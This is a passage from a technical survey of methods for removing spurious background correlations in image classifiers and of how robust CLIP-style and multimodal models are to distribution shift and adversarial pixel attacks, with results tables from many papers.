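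Among the 17 networks, neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under attack correlated significantly with how closely a network agreed with people. Seventeen networks are too few to rule out a modest link, but there is a plausible reason why any link would be weak. Adversarial training trains a network to keep its answer the same within 4/255 of each training photograph. It does not directly constrain the network's answers for images further away, which include many that people recognise easily and most of those from the generator.

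## Can training aimed at spurious correlations remove them?

Some training methods target spurious correlations directly, whereas adversarial training does not directly penalize a network for using the background. The best of these methods raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60–75% to over 90%. Some give more weight to images where the correlation fails, and others change the images. Nearly all require someone to know what the correlation is.

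### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group DRO (for "distributionally robust optimisation"), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group the network serves worst:

min over θ of max over g of E_g[ L(θ, x, y) ]

E_g is the average over the training images in group g. Always training on the group that is currently worst can make training unstable, so the method keeps a weight for each group and changes the weights gradually:

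1. Pick a group at random, draw one of its training images and compute the loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a fixed step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on the image, by a step proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose all four weights start at 0.25 and η is 0.5. The loss is 0.1 in both majority groups, 1.0 for landbirds on water and 2.0 for waterbirds on land. After one update per group, the weights are 0.16, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.42, in that order. After a second round with the same losses, the weight for waterbirds on land is 0.60.

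This fails if the network can memorise its training images. Once every training loss is close to zero, no group is doing badly and the weights have nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly:

| Training on Waterbirds | Worst group, ordinary loss | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, until every image is learned | 60.0% | 76.9% |
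| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The same restrictions make ordinary training worse, because a network that cannot fit all the training images fails on the smallest group first. Accuracy also drops more from training to test images for small groups. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised the 84.6% in the table to 90.5%.

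*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) checked the effect without group accuracies. It edited images to change a bird classifier's output and measured how much the same edits changed the outputs of separate land and water classifiers. The land and water outputs changed less when the bird classifier was trained with Group DRO, which suggests it relies less on the background.

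### Finding the hard images without group labels

Group DRO needs to know the background of every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use an ordinary network's mistakes as a substitute:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop before it memorises the exceptions.
2. List the training images that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network in which each listed image appears λ times per pass and every other image once.

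On Waterbirds, the list contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). They made up 19% of the list, so it had about 257 images. If λ were 50, waterbirds on land would rise from 1.2% of the images in each pass to about 14%.

The list also included many waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed these images, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's success comes from correcting class imbalance.

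The method still needs some group labels to choose λ and the stopping point. Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the test set was only 62.5%. Group labels for 119 validation images were enough to reach 86.9%, but with half as many, accuracy dropped to 76.0%.

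### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) take an ordinarily trained network and replace only its last layer, which turns features into class scores. They collect a small set of images with equal numbers from every group, run them through the remaining layers, and fit a new last layer to the resulting features. A penalty on the new layer's weights discourages the use of unnecessary features. Once the features have been computed, fitting this layer takes minutes on one chip, even for an ImageNet-sized dataset.

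Each study trained its own ordinary network for comparison. The figures are average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds:

| Method | Group labels needed for | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 97.0% / 63.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images | 97.3% / 72.6% | 93.3% / 86.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation images | 98.1% / 74.9% | 94.2% / 92.9% |

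All three methods lower average accuracy by about four points. Some loss is expected when a network stops using the background, because these averages weight the groups as in the training set, where the background usually indicates the correct class. On test images with balanced backgrounds, retraining the last layer raised average accuracy from 91.2% to 93.5% (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*).

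### Had the network already learned the bird?

If a new last layer is enough, the network must already have had features for recognising birds but given them too little weight. Suppose one feature describes the bird and another the background, and each is +1 for water and −1 for land. With a weight of 1 on the bird and 2 on the background, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. With weights of 2 and 0.2, it scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 and is classified correctly.

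Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing trained networks the birds on plain grey. One network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the usual test images to 93.7% on these. For another network, trained without any exceptions, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. They also returned to the stacked images that Shah and colleagues had used to show that networks ignore a photograph when a simple digit gives the answer. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, a new last layer could tell cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained on the photographs alone. At 100% it could not, but a new last layer still worked when a simpler picture, such as a second digit, replaced the photograph.

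Group DRO also seems to work mainly through the last layer. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted new last layers to both ordinary and Group DRO networks. Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1% for the ordinary network and changed from 90.6% to 90.0% for the Group DRO network. If Group DRO had produced better features, its network should still have been more accurate than the ordinary one.

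However, these networks learned much of what they use to recognize birds from earlier training on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. When they trained the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the new layer, accuracy rose only to 92.9%. Results on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence about whether a network can learn a core feature from data in which a shortcut is available. The results on stacked images are better evidence because those networks had no earlier training.

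Le and colleagues found a case where single features seem to mix the real signal with the spurious one. They studied the task of separating malignant from benign skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training pictures showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The classifier still relied on patches to some extent, and heat maps of single units suggest why. Some units responded to the lesion when it was alone, but to the patch when there was one. Retraining the last layer can only change the weight of such a unit as a whole. The heat maps cover few examples, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

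Reliance on texture is also hard to remove this way. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on repainted ImageNet pictures, the network's shape score rose only from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures gives a score of 81%.

The benefit of last-layer retraining comes from better-balanced data, not from retraining itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the share of minority images separately in the initial training set and the retraining set. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the retraining set was the better balanced of the two. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after retraining closely followed that of an ordinary network trained on data with the same balance (correlation above 0.9). Two later methods that seemed to do without group labels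 also balanced the groups indirectly, one by equalising the classes and the other by giving more weight to images that were hard for the first network.

### Replacing the backgrounds

Balancing requires at least a few exceptions. If every waterbird in the data is on water, no choice of weights can separate the bird from the background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, create the missing combinations instead. Their method, AutoBackSwap, has four steps:

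1. Mark which patches belong to the object in a few hundred images (287 for Waterbirds), and train a small network to do the same for the rest.
2. Cut out every object and fill the hole in the background with an image generator.
3. Resize, rotate and shift each object at random, then paste it onto a background taken from a randomly chosen class.
4. Train the classifier on the new pictures.

They compared worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with and without the minority groups in the training data:

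| Method | With minority groups | Without minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues (2021), using known object outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

When the data contains no exceptions to the spurious correlation, last-layer retraining does worse than no correction at all, while AutoBackSwap's performance hardly changes. Scrambled pixels or an unfilled hole often worked nearly as well as a filled-in background, so the quality of the fill matters little.

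Results on Waterbirds probably overstate how well AutoBackSwap works, because the test images are birds pasted onto new backgrounds and the method trains on pictures made in almost the same way. Roder and Schweighofer also report better results than earlier methods on images from a text-to-image generator, to which this objection applies less. But the method can only remove shortcuts in the background. It would not remove cues within the object's outline, such as photographers' habit of showing one species from the side.

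### Rankings that change with the test

Group DRO scores 91.4% in its original paper and 82.2% in the table above, on the same dataset and with the same type of network. Sagawa and colleagues chose their final model by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, while Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary accuracy so that no method would get extra help from group labels. The different selection criteria probably explain much of the 9.2-point gap, which is as large as many of the gains researchers report for new methods.

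The ranking of methods also depends on the dataset. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, last-layer retraining beats Group DRO on Waterbirds (92.9% to 91.4%) but trails it on CelebA (88.3% to 88.9%), where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender.

Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, multiply each class's score by a constant after training. If a network gives a duck in a forest 0.4 for "waterbird" and 0.6 for "landbird", doubling the first score corrects the answer without making the network any better at recognising the duck. The same scaling also causes some landbirds on water to be misclassified as waterbirds. With this adjustment alone, an ordinary network matched or beat recent methods designed to remove spurious correlations. Worst-group accuracy can therefore rise because a method has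 shifted errors from one class to another, and a comparison that leaves out this adjustment may overstate the method's benefit.

### More than one shortcut

Waterbirds has one shortcut, but ordinary photographs can have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a background, and a second object on the right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the car in 95% of the pictures, and so does the second object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The two cues vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither does in 0.25%.

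The table gives accuracy on pictures mixed as in training, then the number of points lost when one or both cues point the wrong way:

| Training | Accuracy | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
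| Last-layer retraining, labels for both cues | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last-layer retraining, background labels only | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Just Train Twice, first network stopped after one pass | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first network stopped after two passes | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

When Group DRO had only background labels, it reduced the classifier's reliance on backgrounds but more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading second object. This happened because the second object still matches the car 95% of the time within every background group, so relying on it easily lowers the training loss in all groups at once.

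Just Train Twice uses no shortcut labels in training, but it has the same problem because the network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass, the ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the balanced validation pictures and the second object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When training stops therefore determines which shortcut the list of mistakes exposes.

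The methods still helped where both cues were wrong. Group DRO with only background labels lost 56.5 points there, compared with 69.2 for ordinary training. But last-layer retraining, which did best of the three on Waterbirds, lost 45.2 points even with labels for both cues, nearly three times as many as Group DRO with the same labels.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that had not been added deliberately. Many training pictures of the class "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation picture lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining its last layer on watermarked pictures reduced the drop in accuracy from 25.4 points to 5.8. Retraining on repainted pictures, which is meant to reduce the use of texture, increased the watermark's effect on the carton class from 30 points to 36. That increase is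 only three pictures, because ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence that removing one shortcut can strengthen another.

Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, such as those with swapped backgrounds or swapped objects. Another layer estimates which kind of change a new picture shows and uses that estimate to weight the last layers' answers. On UrbanCars, the accuracy losses fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7% accuracy on the usual mix of images. The method needs no shortcut labels for individual images, but someone has to list the shortcuts beforehand and have a way to alter each one.

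### Training for both kinds of robustness

None of these methods trains a network to withstand adversarial attacks. Group DRO and Just Train Twice reweight unaltered training images, and last-layer retraining changes only the last layer. The network can keep its non-robust features, so there is little reason to expect it to be much more accurate under attack than an ordinary network.

Wang and colleagues observe that researchers often discuss the two kinds of robustness separately. No published experiment seems to combine Group DRO, Just Train Twice or last-layer retraining with adversarial training and report both worst-group accuracy and robust accuracy for the same network.

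*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) trains networks on images altered so that a classifier assigns them to another class, and labelled as that class, much as Ilyas and colleagues did. When the changes had to look plausible, the networks relied less on backgrounds than networks trained on PGD images, and they outperformed ordinarily trained networks on Waterbirds. This result concerns what networks learn from the altered images, not whether they resist attacks.

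The two goals can also conflict when robustness is measured. Training a network to ignore a spurious feature could lower the network's robust accuracy on a standard test set, where that feature can still help against attacks, as it did with the tinted images of Moayeri and colleagues. Measuring accuracy under attack separately for each group would avoid this problem, because a network that relied on the spurious feature would do badly on the minority groups.

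In principle, the two kinds of training fit together easily:

min over θ of max over g of E_g[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This objective adds the inner maximum of adversarial training to Group DRO. The obstacle is likely to be a shortage of data, because robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning and the smallest Waterbirds group is tiny. In experiments by Clarysse and colleagues, adversarial training even raised the error under attack when the training set was very small.

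Background replacement may combine better with adversarial training than reweighting does. The 1,113 waterbirds and roughly 3,550 land backgrounds in the training set can be combined into almost four million pictures of waterbirds on land, though still of the same 1,113 birds. An experiment that needs less compute would be to retrain the last layer of an adversarially trained network on balanced images and then attack the network. If worst-group accuracy rose and robust accuracy held, the network's reliance on backgrounds would come mostly from how it weights its features, which is far easier to change than the features themselves.

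## Do large models pretrained on web data avoid these errors?

There is good evidence that large models trained on web images make fewer errors when the background or style of a picture changes naturally, though that evidence is weaker than older tests suggested. Size and web data alone give almost no protection against a deliberate attacker.

### Classifying by caption

Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI's CLIP and later models of the same design. CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn pictures and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training on 400 million captioned images moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture x, a user writes a caption such as "A photo of a duck" for every possible class. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write the rule as

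answer = the class k with the highest cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

where tₖ is the caption for class k and the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. If a picture scores 0.27 with the duck caption and 0.24 with the frog caption, the answer is "duck". This is called zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no further training for a new list of classes.

Web data can weaken a spurious correlation by mixing sources. If 95% of the waterbirds in one collection are on water and 60% in another of the same size, 77.5% are on water in the combined data. But mixing helps only where the sources differ. Most photographs of polar bears show snow, and a billion more web images would probably show the same pattern. A model can also lose one shortcut and rely more on another, as happened on UrbanCars.

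Training on captions does not solve the problem either. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, analysed a simplified CLIP with linear encoders, one core feature and one background feature. Suppose the background almost always matches the caption in training. The core feature averages +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the background feature averages +2 or −2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their formula gives an accuracy of about 98% or more where the background matches, and an error rate of about 66% or more where it does not.

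They also fine-tuned real CLIP models on pictures in which each of nine classes usually had its own background colour. CLIP's training objective gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary supervised training when the colours changed, even if the captions named the colour.

### Why older tests looked better

Schlarmann and colleagues measured 87.9% accuracy for the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other artwork. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 35%. Part of that gap comes from CLIP's larger network, but drawings are also common on the web, so they are less of a distribution shift for CLIP than for a network trained on ImageNet photographs.

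Researchers designed most of these older tests around the errors of ImageNet-trained networks. CLIP can therefore do well on them because it lacks ImageNet's shortcuts, even if it has others of its own. Its training data may also include some of the test images. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resisted spurious visual features better than linear classifiers did, but did much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with writing inside the picture.

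### The same animals on different backgrounds

Wang and colleagues built the CounterAnimal dataset to look for shortcuts that CLIP itself relies on. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each of 45 classes, they kept the background on which one CLIP model did best, usually a common one, and the background on which it did worst. This gave 7,174 photographs with the "easy" backgrounds and 5,926 with the "hard" ones. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

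The table shows some of their results for other models, which chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The CLIP networks are listed from smaller (ViT-B) to larger (ViT-bigG):

| Network | Training images | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
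| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| Ordinary ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| Ordinary ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger models and cleaner data both reduce the gap, and cleaner data helps at least as much. Training ViT-B/16 on five times as many LAION images reduced its gap by only one point. Filtering out low-quality data reduced it by four points with half as many images, about as much as moving up to ViT-L/14 did. Filtering cut the gap for ViT-L/14 to 9.4 points, smaller than the gap for the much larger ViT-bigG trained on unfiltered data.

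The ImageNet-trained networks had smaller gaps than CLIP models of similar accuracy, but this comparison is biased against CLIP because the test's backgrounds were chosen using a CLIP model's errors. The older tests have the same flaw in the opposite direction. The result shows that web-trained models have shortcuts of their own, but it does not show that ImageNet training is generally safer.

### How much of the gap is due to the background?

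Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, question whether CounterAnimal measures reliance on backgrounds. Their method groups similar patches of an image, hides each group from CLIP's image encoder, and measures how much the image's similarity to the predicted caption falls. If the most important patches lie mainly outside the object, they attribute the error to the background.

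CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the method attributed only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors to the background. Background errors therefore affected 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which would explain less than two points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

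But the method could miss some effects of the background. Suppose the animal alone scores 0.26 for "jaguar" and 0.27 for "cheetah", and a forest usually adds 0.02 to the "jaguar" score. On bare ground, CLIP answers "cheetah" because the forest is missing, but the patches that support "cheetah" are all on the animal.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) avoids this problem by isolating the animal before classification. The gap stayed at about 10 points for a strong CLIP model trained on DataComp and about 6 points for another strong CLIP model trained on a different filtered collection. Most of the gap in these models therefore probably comes from other differences between the photographs, such as the animal's pose or distance.

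Changing the background directly still affects the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land in the Waterbirds test. Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 kinds of scene, which lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points. The editor may also have altered some of the objects.

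Shrinking the objects in these pictures lowered the same model's accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0% and raised the share of errors attributed to the background from 15.6% to 33.9%. The best of the 18 models, a ViT-H trained on filtered data, fell from 65.2% to 39.3%. Background errors affected about 25% of the pictures with small objects for ViT-L/14 trained on LAION, 22% for ViT-bigG trained on the same data, and 20% for ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp. This again suggests that cleaner data helps at least as much as a larger network.

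### CLIP under attack

The ViT-L/14 model that scored 87.9% on ImageNet-R fell to 0.0% when Schlarmann and colleagues attacked it using knowledge of the image encoder's parameters and a budget of 2/255, half the usual ImageNet budget. Learning to recognise drawings had given the model no measurable resistance to attack. This fits the finding that CLIP matches noise-like images to almost any caption.

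Adversarial fine-tuning restores part of the lost accuracy. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) introduced a method now known as TeCoA, which trains the image encoder to match attacked images with the captions of their correct classes. TeCoA raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

TeCoA uses the captions of only one set of classes, so it can distort the embeddings that other classes need. Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, uses neither captions nor labels. It trains the new encoder φ to keep each attacked picture close to where the original encoder φ₀ put the clean one:

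loss = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

A small loss limits how much an image's similarity to any caption can change. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if the image's embedding moves by a distance d, its cosine similarity with any caption changes by at most 2d divided by the embedding's original length. If an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, the limit is 0.1, so the answer cannot change if the best caption leads the next best by more than 0.2.

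They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 with each method for two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets that they did not use in fine-tuning:

| Method and training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
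| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The robustness transfers to other datasets, but at a training budget of 4/255, clean accuracy on them falls by 19 points for TeCoA and 12 for FARE. TeCoA's clean accuracy on ImageNet rises because it trains on ImageNet's labels, so a test on ImageNet alone would miss this loss. The losses also vary by dataset. FARE at 4/255 lowers clean accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images, but only from 99.3% to 96.0% on ten common kinds of object and animal (STL-10). The tests used just two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the full suite might lower the robust scores slightly.

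Newer methods have mostly changed the data or attacks used in fine-tuning. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on a single classification dataset limits how well robustness transfers, because this training differs so much from CLIP's original training. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that attacks computed against simple captions may fail against richer descriptions. It reports better robustness across 16 datasets after training on attacks computed against the richer descriptions.

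*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that its method averaged 43.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on 15 datasets including ImageNet, while TeCoA averaged 37.6%, FARE 37.2% and the original CLIP 2.7%. Its method reached only 17.7% on satellite images. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) reports higher clean accuracy than TeCoA in every comparison and higher than FARE in nearly all of them.

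Large-scale adversarial training may help more than scale alone. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) identifies large-scale adversarial pretraining on images and text as the critical factor in whether an image encoder's robustness carries over to a multimodal model that combines it with a language model. Even so, protection against pixel attacks does not prevent every error. According to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), robustness-enhanced models often lose accuracy on standard tests and fail to generalise across types of misleading image. SigLIP2, a newer alternative to CLIP, held up best in that comparison.

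### Does reasoning about the picture help?

A multimodal model can describe what it sees step by step before answering. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, tested this on 200 ImageNet-like pictures with changes of up to 16/255. Other researchers had computed the changes on different networks, so these were transfer attacks. Three of the models were versions of LLaVA-1.5, which connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model. One had the ordinary encoder, one had a FARE encoder, and the third, Delta2, had adversarial training throughout:

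| Model | Clean, direct answer | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the two larger models from 1,000, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, the larger models lost most of their accuracy under attack, and reasoning recovered little of it.

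McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps on attacked pictures only if the model is already robust. The table supports this only weakly. Reasoning corrected a net 13 attacked pictures for the ordinary LLaVA and 19 for the FARE version. The gain of 13 was not significant at their threshold of 0.01 but would have been at the more common 0.05.

Their test of InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, is more convincing. Thousands of words of reasoning per picture significantly improved its accuracy on attacked images only after they fine-tuned its image encoder with FARE. On an attacked picture of a weevil, the version without FARE described the beetle's snout as absent in its reasoning and gave the wrong answer. More reasoning cannot easily correct an error the encoder has already made. McDonald and colleagues also cite an earlier result for OpenAI's o1, in which the most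 reasoning tested lowered the attack success rate on these pictures only from 46% to 39%.

### Objects in unexpected places

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked multimodal models whether an object was in a picture, using scenes that were misleading without an attacker. In a small controlled test, they kept the pictures the same but switched from asking about objects that suited the scene, such as a bat on a baseball field, to asking about ones that were present but out of place, such as a vehicle. They also asked about plausible objects that were absent. GPT-5's F1 score, which is close to accuracy on such balanced questions, fell from 100 to 61, and Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 98 to 58. Guessing would give about 50.

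Object size alone does not explain the drop, though it could explain part of it because unexpected objects are often small. GPT-5 did about ten points worse on both large and small objects. On the full benchmark of 2,000 questions, it found 84.3% of the large objects that were present, compared with 94.3% on an older test with more typical questions. For small objects, the figures were 67.9% and 78.2%. GPT-5 also helped to select the unexpected objects, which may have made the benchmark harder for it than for other models.

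Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step did not help. Its score on the full benchmark went from 79.6 to 78.5. Reinforcement learning on 600 similar questions raised the score to 82.8. That training rewarded correct answers about objects that conflicted with their surroundings, which ordinary photographs rarely show. Scores also rose from 87.5 to 90.5 on another benchmark, so the model had learned more than the format of the questions. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

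Text can also mislead multimodal models. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3 questions about pictures, with unrelated sentences added. Accuracy generally fell, and the models answered "no" more often. The effect was stronger when the prompt introduced the sentence as a possible caption. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) pairs pictures of unexpected scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave, with text that gives the expected but wrong answer, "leftovers".
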